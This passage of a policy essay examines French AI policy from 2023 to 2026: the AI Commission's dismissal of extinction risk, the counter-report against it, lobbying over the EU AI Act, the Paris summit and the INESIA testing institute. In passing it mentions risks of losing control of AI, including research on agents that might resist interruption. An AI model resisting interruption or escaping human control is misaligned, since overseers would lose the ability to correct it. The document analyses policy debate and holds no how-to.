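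The commission answers these worries by arguing that every technology that changed daily life aroused fears, some imaginary and some real. People wrongly feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but railway accidents did happen, and in 1900 some people feared electrocution in the street. The commission says AI likewise has risks, which call for a proportionate response.

The railway example shows that some fears of a new technology are unfounded, which nobody disputes, but it does not help anyone decide which fears of AI are unfounded. It also has the same weakness as LeCun's comparison with early jetliners, because railway engineers survived the accidents and could learn from them.

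The commission then sorts the risks into three kinds. One is imperfection, such as confident false answers and biased training data. Another is malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. The commission sees no sign that AI will permanently favour criminals over the people who protect the public, as long as the protectors adopt it too. It adds that generative AI does not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search does.

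For that last claim, the commission cites a red-team study published in early 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a language model. The plans made with a model were not measurably better. But the study covered only the planning of biological attacks, not the production of all three kinds of weapons, and it tested models from 2023. The commission therefore claimed more than the study showed, although it did hedge with the word "appear".

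Systemic risks, the third kind, can affect "even humanity as a whole". The commission first discusses jobs and the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries and companies, then returns to extinction. It writes that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity's existence. Because such prospects are hypothetical and may never materialise, it argues, they cannot be the "alpha and omega" of a country's approach to AI. But it says they call for vigilance, so France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and have the institutions to respond to new risks.

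The section offers little evidence for its claims. Of its four footnotes, one identifies the declaration, two cite surveys and the last cites RAND. None supports the statement that today's AI poses no existential threat. Few signatories would have denied it anyway, since they were worried about future systems, which a claim about the models of March 2024 does not address.

The phrase "let alone" also implies that a machine must surpass people at everything before it could threaten them all. Russell's coffee robot is much less capable than that. A machine far better than people at computer security and strategy but bad at poetry might be dangerous enough. The crisis that Ganascia, Berthier and Kempf describe, in which harmless automated systems trigger one another, would not require superior intelligence. The commission may have had something like this in mind, because its diagram of risks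 lists "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", though the accompanying text explains neither.

The commission's practical conclusion is better than its argument. Someone could want the state to test advanced models whether they think extinction is a real possibility or very unlikely. On this point the commission was more cautious than its opening "No" suggests.

### How close this is to LeCun's own case

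LeCun and the commission both argue against alarm, but their claims differ. LeCun says that machines will one day exceed human intelligence and still not threaten humanity. The commission says only that present machines neither exceed human intelligence nor threaten humanity, and it leaves the future open. Its discussion also omits his main arguments, which concern evolved instincts, guardrails and the compounding errors of LLMs. Nor does it accuse the signatories of seeking regulatory capture, although they included the leaders of three large AI companies and the commission worried a great deal about large companies elsewhere in its report.

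One passage is closer to the older French sceptics than to LeCun. In explaining how a language model picks each word, the commission writes that such models do not understand the meaning of words, images or sound, and that people project meaning onto the output. This is close to Searle's Chinese room argument, which de Ganay and Gillot had used in 2017, and to Julia's long-standing public claim that AI is not intelligent. LeCun also says that LLMs understand little, but he says this is because they have the wrong design and have learned too little about the physical world.

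LeCun's influence is easier to suspect in other parts of the text. The commission expects future models to reason and understand the physical world, and assistants to accompany people in all their tasks. Both were already favourite themes of his in 2023.

The commission also supports an "open ecosystem" of developers, which it thinks can make AI safer, partly by helping to produce countermeasures against malicious uses. LeCun makes the same argument when he says the good side's AI will police the bad side's. But Mensch also had good reason to argue for openness, as did Aghion, who has spent much of his career studying how competition affects innovation. Aghion gave Parliament four reasons for open models, and none depends on LeCun's views about extinction. Outsiders can check the models, users can adapt them to their own language, fewer companies need to use energy to train their own, and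 new firms can enter the market more cheaply.

### The Pause IA counter-report

The most detailed criticism of the commission's treatment of risk came in a counter-report by a group led by Maxime Fournes for Pause IA, an association that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Fourteen experts endorsed the counter-report in whole or in part. Readers can check most of its four main charges against the commission's own text.

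Fournes's group correctly objected that the commission had no specialist in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep very capable systems under human control. Boujemaa worked on responsible AI, Bensamoun on law, and Varoquaux and LeCun were leading researchers in machine learning, but none of the fifteen members had made a career of studying loss of control. A chart in the report counts the commission's expertise in five areas, none of which is safety: sovereignty and competitiveness, research and training, ethics and society, public services, and international affairs. Each area scores between 22 and 25, so most of the thirty members and rapporteurs must have counted as experts in nearly all of them.

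The section on fear shows no trace of hearings that filled the gap in the Commission's expertise. This weakens the possible defence that fifteen members cannot cover every speciality and that the 600 hearings could make up for this.

The group is also right that the commission left out the research field in that section. Seven years earlier, de Ganay and Gillot had been at least as dismissive of superintelligence, but they had met Bostrom and described Google's work on agents that might resist interruption. The commission cites nobody who works on the problem. It does devote four pages elsewhere to a related subject, giving France the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and the last of its twelve questions is whether to prepare for an AI smarter than people. But that question gets two pages, compared with seven for jobs, and none of the commission's six main lines of action is about research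 on control.

The third charge, that the commission confused the pause letter with the extinction statement, is the easiest to confirm. The text describes the extinction statement, but the footnote cites *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published ten weeks earlier. The figure of 60 signatories is also too low for either document.

The footnote error matters because Hinton signed only the second text, so a reader who looked up the first would not find his name. The commission also did not mention that Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had endorsed the warning. A reader of the section could easily conclude that the warning came from sixty panicked celebrities. LeCun, a member of the commission, knew better, because he had debated Bengio on the subject in Toronto three months before the first session. He may not have checked the footnotes, or even read the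 draft closely.

The last charge concerns conflicts of interest, and Fournes's group cited LeCun's job at Meta among others. The interests were real, since Mistral could expect to gain from the fund, the tax credit and the public support for computing power, and Meta from the recommendation to give open models legal certainty. Mistral's chief executive and its adviser Cédric O both sat on the commission, and O was also lobbying over the EU's AI Act during those months.

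But the commission's recommendations did not always suit its members' employers, which included Google and Meta. The commission complained that three American companies dominate cloud computing, and Aghion named Google as one of them before Parliament. It also wanted to make full use of European competition law, including the Digital Markets Act, which applies to Meta.

The same caution applies to the section on fear. Companies that sell AI generally prefer an unafraid public and light regulation. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement, so Barral's employer had no single position for her to defend. Conflicts of interest are a good reason to ask for more evidence than the commission gave, but they don't show which members wanted the word "No".

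The commission could have reduced the suspicion by listing its members' employers beside their names and saying who had stayed out of which discussions. Its statement of independence covers only the government and Parliament, but Fournes's group questioned its independence from companies.

### The co-chairs before Parliament

Aghion and Bouverot presented the report on 26 March 2024 at a joint hearing of the Senate's foresight delegation and OPECST, the parliamentary science office that de Ganay and Gillot had worked for. The hearing shows what the co-chairs chose to emphasise and what members of Parliament wanted to know. It took place before the counter-report appeared, so the co-chairs could not have been responding to it.

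During the 95-minute session, senators and deputies asked about investment, deepfakes, fraud, rural areas, semiconductors, the French language and the environment. Nobody asked about the commission members' employers or mentioned extinction or loss of control. Senator Sylvie Vermeillet came closest to those risks when she asked whether AI would develop at the expense of human intelligence. Aghion replied that AI was a tool that would relieve people of tedious tasks.

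Bouverot described the commission's attitude as reasoned optimism. She said that AI, like every technology, carried risks, "sociétaux et environnementaux notamment" ("societal and environmental in particular"), and that France had understood the dangers of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake. She also praised a new institute on AI and society, founded by the École normale supérieure and Université Paris Dauphine, for its complete independence from the large technology companies. The commission itself would not have met that standard, as two of its fifteen members worked for Google and Meta.

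Aghion took the fear of AI to be about mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. Yet his argument for growth included the idea that AI can improve itself, which worries safety researchers. He told Parliament that this ability could make AI an extraordinary research tool. I. J. Good based his 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion on the same possibility. Aghion meant something much milder, that inventions would come faster in an economy people still run. The commission was willing to imagine AI permanently raising the rate of discovery, but in its section on fear it did not ask whether AI research might also speed up.

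LeCun came up once, when Aghion named him as a great French figure in AI and regretted that such people often go abroad to work. Neither co-chair cited him on risk.

### A parliamentary body without LeCun

OPECST is the best available comparison, because its members are deputies and senators and LeCun was never one of them. Its chair in 2024, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, told the March hearing that people needed to know more about AI to avoid "fantasmes". He said some people saw a risk of mass unemployment and the replacement of humans, while others saw a miracle cure that would create growth by magic. He wanted less science fiction and more action. The commission had similarly called for neither excessive pessimism nor excessive optimism. Piednoir spoke before either co-chair did, but the report had already been public for two weeks.

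OPECST was already working on its own study of AI. Its report, *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), went to both chambers at the end of November. The three rapporteurs came from the far right, the centre right and the Socialist party, and none worked for a technology company. At the March hearing Alexandre Sabatou, the only one of the three to speak, had asked whether €25 billion would be enough to challenge the American giants, how Europe could build a chip industry with so little money, and whether the AI Act would constrain France. He shared the commission's concern about national weakness.

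OPECST also works to a different standard. At a session on AI in 2024-25, its chair reminded members that its reports should reach the widest possible scientific consensus and avoid party politics. Consensus is hard to reach on extinction risk, since the winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about it. The AI Commission could simply tell readers not to be afraid because it needed just a majority of its own members, but rapporteurs who applied OPECST's standard strictly could only describe the disagreement.

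The office had not always met that standard itself. Its 2017 report, written without LeCun's help, had called the idea of imminent superintelligence a fantasy. Its 2024 hearing, which LeCun did not attend, had a similar tone. Since the office took this attitude before LeCun's public campaign and again in his absence, his seat on the commission is unlikely to explain why the commission took it too.

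### What LeCun may have added

LeCun had closer contact with French experts on the commission than anywhere else in French public life. He had a vote, a reason to speak about existential risk and up to 23 occasions to do so before the people writing the national advice. How many he used is unknown, and he was living in New York at the time. He was also talking to colleagues who needed little persuading. Julia had published his own scepticism in 2019, and within weeks of the publication of the commission's report Mensch called AGI a matter of religious faith, for reasons that owed little to LeCun.

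The timing therefore gives little support to the idea that LeCun changed minds on the commission. No member is known to have arrived worried about extinction and left reassured. The report's wording gives some evidence of his influence on openness, assistants and the physical world, but hardly any on extinction, where none of his distinctive arguments appear.

The government's instructions are the strongest alternative explanation for the commission's lack of alarm about AI. A body asked to put France at the forefront of AI was unlikely to advise the public to fear it, whoever its members were. The commission estimated that the United States was investing 20 times as much in AI as France, and warned that doing nothing would mean a "historic downgrade". People worried about that decline have little attention left for a hypothetical danger. The government also chose the members. If it appointed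 LeCun because he was reassuring as well as famous, his presence is partly a result of the official attitude and cannot be its cause.

The report might still have differed in another way if the government had given LeCun's seat to Bengio, who also won the Turing Award, speaks French and holds the Legion of Honour. With one of the signatories among its members, the commission could hardly have referred to sixty unnamed personalities in the section on fear. It might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to report the opposing argument accurately. LeCun's presence, as an eminent scientist who thought the argument absurd, made it easier for his colleagues to leave it out, even if he never raised the subject.

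The section moves from a flat "No" to a call for vigilance and for testing advanced systems. Two camps may have negotiated the text, or one careful rapporteur may have written it alone. The commission's minutes and drafts would show which. A first draft without the call for vigilance would suggest that a member pushed back, and a marginal comment from LeCun would be stronger evidence of his influence than any similarity in phrasing. Without those papers, it is impossible to know who wrote "horror scenarios", who objected, or how large a majority of the fifteen members supported the consensus.

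## France's position on the EU AI Act and at the Paris summit

The AI Commission could only give advice. While it was still meeting, the French government was in Brussels negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and trying to keep binding rules on the most powerful models out of it. In February 2025 the government hosted a world summit on AI in Paris, where the danger of losing control of such models got far less attention than it had at the first summit, in Britain. France's negotiating position and the summit's emphasis suited LeCun, but they also suited a country that had just gained a promising AI company and wanted foreign investors to build data centres there.

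### The quarrel over foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can build into their products. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, is an example. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, did not mention such models. It graded legal duties by the risk of each use, so a system for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. A foundation model fits this scheme badly because the same model can do both jobs.

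According to *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, a Le Monde article by Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) that eleven other specialists also signed, the member states added general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act in November 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models themselves. They would have to manage and reduce risks, document their models well enough for other companies to rely on them, and let independent experts test them before release and regularly afterwards.

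On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against these duties. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct instead and to publish a data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Developers could be penalised only for repeated breaches of the code. France had led the resistance. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that French opposition, which Germany and Italy came to support, had put the whole law at risk by 10 November. A European Parliament official called the joint paper "a declaration of war".

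The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology. This is reasonable for many harms, since a model harms a job applicant only when someone uses it to reject them. The argument is weaker for defects that only the developer can find or fix. Bengio and his co-signatories pointed out that even the designers of foundation models do not understand precisely how the models work. If the law applied almost entirely to companies that build products with these models, those companies would be responsible for faults in something they had not made. Many of those companies would be French, so the signatories were also appealing to the national interest.

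Neither side mentioned extinction. The fourteen specialists warned of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and the three governments wrote about codes and penalties. LeCun's argument that machines have no evolved wish to dominate was not relevant to a dispute over who should pay for testing. Chatila's signature also shows that a French expert could doubt superintelligence and still oppose the government's position. De Ganay and Gillot had cited him in 2017 among the experts who supported their dismissal of superintelligence, and six years later he joined Bengio in asking for binding rules.

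### Mistral and its former minister

Two days before the joint paper, Arthur Mensch had made much the same argument for Mistral. Willison (2023), a programmer, recorded on his blog that Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C. Mensch said that although someone could use C to write malicious software, the law bans the malicious software and does not regulate C. But a C program does only what a programmer wrote, while developers often learn what a foundation model can do only by testing it after training, and Parliament wanted to require that testing.

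Cédric O, France's digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022, later advised Mistral on public affairs. According to the record of a parliamentary hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023 through his consulting company, and advised Mistral until February 2024. During that time he also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

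Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, argues that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha tipped the negotiations. Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department when the company was little more than two months old, and Macron invited them to dinner at the Élysée. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, was also a guest. He wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had been able to "say something one week" and see the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu may overrate his influence on Macron, but his remark is more direct evidence of such influence than anything that connects Macron with LeCun.

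Many senators objected to Cédric O's double role. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, which polices conflicts of interest, had barred him from lobbying and from holding shares in the sector for three years after he left office, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. PYMNTS, a business news site, quoted the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accusing O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the law. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, denied the allegations and said that preventing such conflicts was the High Authority's job. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* reported in June 2024 that the authority had opened a file on him, which does not mean he broke any rule.

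O told the deputies under oath in May 2026 that his positions had not changed "d'un iota". Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying in 2022, when he was a minister, that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with a different framework from America's. The two statements are not quite contradictory. He told the deputies that the original Act was very balanced and that he regretted the delay to its rules on high-risk uses, including products for children, although those rules would burden his new company. He objected to rules that apply to a model because of its power, regardless of how people use it.

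He blamed these rules on "Elon Musk's letter", evidently the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, which Musk signed. He said the letter had prompted the European Commission to regulate large models urgently, and that the provisions he opposed appeared only in September 2023. But Parliament had voted for its own version of the duties in June, and member states had added general-purpose systems in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. O's account fits only the last step, when negotiators singled out the most powerful models.

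### Macron's objection and the final law

Macron supported Mistral before the AI Act became law. At VivaTech on 14 June 2023, he announced €500 million to "create champions" in AI, according to AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). Vanham (2023), covering the event for Fortune, contrasted American AI leaders who were warning Washington that the technology might "destroy humanity" with Macron, who promised to "invest like crazy". Mensch was on stage with him and asked the first question. Macron's answer lasted 16 minutes, according to French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023).

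On 11 December, days after negotiators in Brussels reached a deal in a 36-hour session, Macron told an audience in Toulouse that the new rules were "not a good idea". According to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023), he said that Europe was far behind China and the United States, that it risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and that the British would not face the same restrictions. He said Europe would have to reconsider the rules if it lost leading companies because of them. He did not argue that the models were harmless. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law and one of its strongest supporters, was also French.

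France got part of what it wanted. The law kept binding duties for developers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose models, but set two levels of duties. Every developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, although open models are exempt from some of these duties. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that only GPT-4 met that threshold at the time.

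Mensch told Le Monde that the final law was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. Mistral's critics had already doubted that the cost would be prohibitive. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, published an estimate that compliance would add about 1 per cent to the cost of developing a model somewhat smaller than GPT-4. O still maintained in 2026 that the threshold made no sense, and said that developers who crossed it had to ask for authorisation, though they only have to notify the European Commission. He also worried about small companies, but few of them could spend the tens of millions of dollars that a training run of that size cost in 2023. His stronger point is that the cost of training will fall.

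The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks to watch. This wording comes from the declaration that France and 27 other countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November 2023, seventeen days before the joint paper. France therefore tried to remove the duties that put this concern into effect, but later approved a law that treats loss of control as a subject for regulation.

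The sovereignty argument lost some of its appeal in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. In 2025, Mistral nevertheless signed the European code of practice for large models, which covers loss of control, while Meta, LeCun's employer, refused to sign.

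### Whether LeCun moved the government

LeCun had an early chance to do so. On 8 June 2023, Macron received a group of AI experts at the Élysée with Barrot and the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire. The guests included LeCun, Mensch of Mistral, Joëlle Barral of Google, and Antoine Bordes, who had worked at FAIR before joining the defence company Helsing. Bloomberg's *Macron Polishes France’s AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023) reported, citing people who knew about the private meeting, that they discussed AI's good and bad effects on society and the forthcoming AI Act. Macron mostly wanted to listen. A week later, Meta and the think tank Renaissance Numérique held a members-only discussion with LeCun in Paris, announced as *“OFF-The-Record Meeting” with Yann LeCun* (2023). Few scientists had such access to French policymakers that month, though Mensch had the same access to the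 president.

Before the Bletchley summit, LeCun told the Financial Times that the idea of today's AI annihilating humanity was "preposterous", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's AI optimism is overblown*. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports his warning that regulating open models would leave AI in the hands of a few American and Chinese companies. After the December deal on the AI Act, he complained on social media that the rules on foundation models had been "Added late in the text".

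The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that the idea dated from mid-May 2022 and came from the French government, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations. But Marcus conflated the French text of 2022, which covered general-purpose systems, with the duties tied to a model's computing power, which did come late, so LeCun's complaint is partly defensible.

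In May 2022 the French government was ready to extend the AI Act to general-purpose systems, but by November 2023 it was leading the opposition to rules for the models underlying them. LeCun's opinion of existential risk had hardly changed in between, so it does not easily explain why France's position did. In the meantime, the release of ChatGPT had made the market look worth competing for, and the founding of Mistral had given the state a company to protect.

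The German case supports this explanation. Aleph Alpha's executives had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, between June and November 2023, and they argued in lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications and not models. The German government adopted this argument. Germany signed the same paper as France, although LeCun had no seat on a German commission and no laboratory in Berlin. Italy also signed it without having a company comparable to Mistral, so national champions cannot fully explain the position either. The Italian government may have cared more about siding with the EU's two largest member states.

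The phrase officials repeated most, that the law should regulate uses and not the technology, sounds like LeCun. Andrew Ng, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in *Keep Open Source Free* that both he and LeCun had drawn this distinction, and thought France and Germany had good reason to object. But the European Commission had drafted the law on the same principle in 2021, and Mensch and Aleph Alpha were themselves pressing it on ministers, so the resemblance is little evidence of where any particular official got the idea.

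No French official is known to have cited LeCun in defence of the November paper. In 2026, O cited Luc Julia's example that no regulation covers hammers but the law forbids hitting people with them. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike. O also mentioned LeCun, but as an entrepreneur who had raised a billion euros on a simple idea. He thought LeCun would probably fail and that this was no bad thing.

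LeCun may have reassured ministers who wanted to protect a start-up from safety rules. In June 2023, they could have heard from him, a Turing laureate, that the rules were not needed to prevent a catastrophe. That would have made the industrial choice easier without causing it. Notes from the Élysée meeting might show whether anyone asked him about this.

### From Bletchley to Paris

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, one of the four discussions on risk was about losing control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The governments declared that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. China and the United States signed the declaration. France agreed to host the next full summit.

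The Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit and had a wider scope than the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. It had five themes: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Loss of control came under trust, along with disinformation and other concerns. The first priorities in the final declaration were narrowing the digital divide between countries and making AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The signatories praised the previous summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm.

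The minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, defended the wider agenda before deputies the following month (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz*, 2025). She said France had invited countries from around the world, not only those that develop the best-known models, because AI must benefit countries that have no AI companies. That is a fair reason to discuss access and energy, since a government with no laboratories can do little about the control of frontier models. But it doesn't explain why France dropped a sentence that 28 governments had already accepted.

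Chappaz listed among the summit's results Current AI, a public-private foundation with an initial €400 million for public-interest projects and open models. The AI Commission had proposed a similar international fund, and its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, had become Macron's special envoy for the summit. The commission's ideas, and perhaps LeCun's on openness, most clearly reached the summit through the fund and Bouverot's appointment. In her opening statement, Chappaz spoke at length about cyberattacks and foreign interference but did not mention loss of control. She repeated that Europe's law should govern uses of AI, not the technology.

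Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, the speech that closed the first day, did not mention catastrophic risk either. He spoke about the €109 billion of private investment that companies had promised for France, offered them nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and promised to approve data centres as fast as the state had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He was speaking mainly to investors and left regulation for the next day's session with heads of government, so the omission is weaker evidence than it would be in a speech on safety. It still shows that he saw the occasion as a chance to attract investment. A year earlier, at the opening of Google's new AI centre in Paris, Le Maire (2024), in *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l’occasion de l’ouverture du Hub IA*, had complained to the company's chief executive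 that Europe tends to regulate before it innovates. The wish to attract investment can explain this complaint, but the wish to protect Mistral cannot, because Google is one of its competitors.

About sixty countries signed the declaration, including China and the summit's co-chair, India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government wanted more on national security and a clearer account of global governance. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The French government was therefore not the most hostile to AI safety at the summit, and it would be implausible to attribute Vance's attitude to LeCun.

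### The International AI Safety Report and LeCun's part in the summit

The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific review of the dangers of general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. He and 95 other experts published it as the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. According to the report, existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, and experts disagreed widely about the coming years, with some finding it implausible and others likely. The report therefore included LeCun's side of the debate, although Bengio has a firm opinion of his own on the question.

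Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI, represented the country on the report's advisory panel, and Gaël Varoquaux, who had served on the AI Commission with LeCun, was one of the report's senior advisers. The French government thus helped produce the report and received it, but built little on it, since the signatories of the declaration made no commitment in response to its findings. Bengio said afterwards that the summit had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a missed opportunity.

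In November 2024, OPECST's three parliamentary rapporteurs summarized their study in *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) and announced five recommendations for the summit. They began by writing that the spectre of AI feeds "irrational anxieties" as well as excessive expectations. On existential risk, they contrasted Elon Musk, who fears that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, with Yann LeCun, who thinks that present AI is very far from the Singularity because it has no common sense or real autonomy.

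This official French text does cite LeCun on the subject, and it shows how his name could sway readers. It sets a worried businessman against LeCun, a Turing laureate, when the rapporteurs could have chosen Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics and shares the worry. A reader would wrongly conclude that the scientists are all on one side. But the rapporteurs used LeCun to illustrate a disagreement. They called superhuman AI an "uncertain hypothesis" in their own words, citing weak evidence that larger models keep getting better. OPECST had also been dismissing superintelligence since 2017.

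At the scientific conference that opened the summit week, LeCun argued that LLMs were the wrong route to human-level AI and advised researchers pursuing that goal not to work on them. Others there had similar doubts. Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* quotes Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher from Berkeley, who used the phrase "hype and hysteria" for claims by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that human-level AI was close. Jordan added that it would happen some day. By then the organisers had settled the agenda and the companies had negotiated their investments, so the talks came too late to shape either.

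### An institute to test what France had called safe

Ten days before the summit, the government created INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It brings together four public bodies: Inria, the state's cybersecurity agency, the national testing laboratory, and a team of specialists in regulating digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry oversee it. Its tasks include analysing systemic risks to national security and testing the performance and reliability of AI models.

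France had several reasons to act then. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had joined the governments that agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes. Most of the others already had an institute, and France was about to host them in Paris without one. French experts had also asked for something similar. The AI Commission wanted the state to be able to evaluate advanced models, and Institut Montaigne, a think tank close to business, had argued for a French authority in *Pour une autorité française de l’IA*. The AI Act's duties would also apply to the largest models from August 2025, so the state needed people who could test them.

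INESIA is a modest institute with no legal existence apart from its member bodies. The British government, by contrast, gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million at the start. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), its AI strategy dossier from the same winter, describes France as a country that has become "une championne de l'IA". Ministers spoke far more often about champions and data centres than about INESIA, which Chappaz left out of her opening statement to the deputies.

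Even so, INESIA is the best evidence that LeCun did not set French policy on advanced AI. The government sided with him when his position suited Mistral and foreign investors. But its international commitments and its security services pushed it towards testing, which his case gave it no reason to do. LeCun could accept the institute without contradicting himself, since he expects engineers to make AI safe by testing it. But a government as certain as he is that AI won't cause human extinction is unlikely to have put systemic risks under its national security secretariat, unless it had only risks such as cyberattacks in mind.

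## French critics of LeCun's view, and what surveys show

INESIA met only a small part of what French critics of the official attitude were asking for. The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA and Pause IA argue that France underestimates the danger of losing control of AI, while some French researchers base their criticism on systems that companies already run. Whether these critics argue with LeCun or mostly ignore him is one sign of how much he matters in the French debate. Polls are another, because if LeCun's reassurances had shaped public opinion, the French should be unusually calm about AI.

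### Organisations that fear a loss of control

The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is an independent think tank that does research, training and policy work on major AI risks. *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, an issue of its newsletter, covers killer robots among other subjects, so CeSIA's interests go beyond extinction.

On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the president of the European Commission. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, joined them. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains that they wanted the Commission to apply existing law. The Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, have the models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

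CeSIA presents this as a question of sovereignty, meaning the EU's ability to enforce its own laws. Macron and Mensch had used sovereignty to argue for lighter rules. Both arguments can be right, because Europe depends on foreign suppliers if it has no AI companies of its own, and it has little say in what those suppliers sell if it cannot make them hand over a document.

LeCun's theory of intelligence hardly matters to this dispute. A regulator can reasonably ask how a developer tested its model even if extinction is nearly impossible. When CeSIA complained in May 2026 that French policy ignored the public, it criticised Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, but did not mention LeCun.

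Pause IA asks for more. Its president, Maxime Fournes, has worked in AI for over ten years and wants a pause until people have agreed on rules, according to Obsant (2026), a private French website whose author collects warnings about AI. Fournes speaks of an existential threat, and the author presents him as relaying the views of many researchers. His group's 2024 counter-report on the AI Commission named LeCun as a Meta employee with a conflict of interest.

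Critics who appeal to researchers' opinions can be told that LeCun is a researcher too. Obsant, a private website, responds by appealing to rank. It says that nobody can ignore a "prix Nobel" who warns of an existential threat in his own field, and adds that he is the most cited scientist in the world. This is evidently Bengio, whose Turing Award journalists often call the Nobel Prize of computing. French editors and officials have deferred to LeCun for the same kind of reason. Obsant is only one website, but it does show that scientific prestige can increase French readers' fear of AI as well as reduce it.

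### Researchers who start from today's systems

Lê Nguyên Hoang graduated from École Polytechnique, earned a doctorate in Montreal, and worked on AI security at MIT and at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, his YouTube channel, Science4All, has more than 220,000 subscribers, and he co-founded and is president of Tournesol, a project in which volunteers rate videos to improve recommendations.

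He mainly criticizes recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which video or post a person sees next. In 2019 he and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another computer scientist, published *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, a French book about making AI "robustly beneficial". French writers had been mocking the fear of superintelligence for several years by then, but the book treated controlling AI as a serious problem, three years before ChatGPT came out.

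Russell had used the same example against LeCun that autumn. A recommendation algorithm can do harm without human-level intelligence, so LeCun's point that human-level AI is still far off does not address this harm. The example also tests LeCun's belief that engineers notice and correct bad objectives, because a company that earns money from a bad objective has a reason to be slow to notice it.

LeCun's critics can accept his 2019 reply that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and still object that Facebook alone decided what was wrong and when it was fixed. This objection doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction. People who fear extinction could make it, but so could people who think the subject distracts from what the platforms are doing now.

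Hoang went to the same school as Mensch and Lample and concluded that AI safety was urgent. His example shows that the school's graduates are not all sceptical of AI risk, though one graduate does not refute the idea that schooling explains the scepticism of Mistral's founders.

### Bengio, and what LeCun replies

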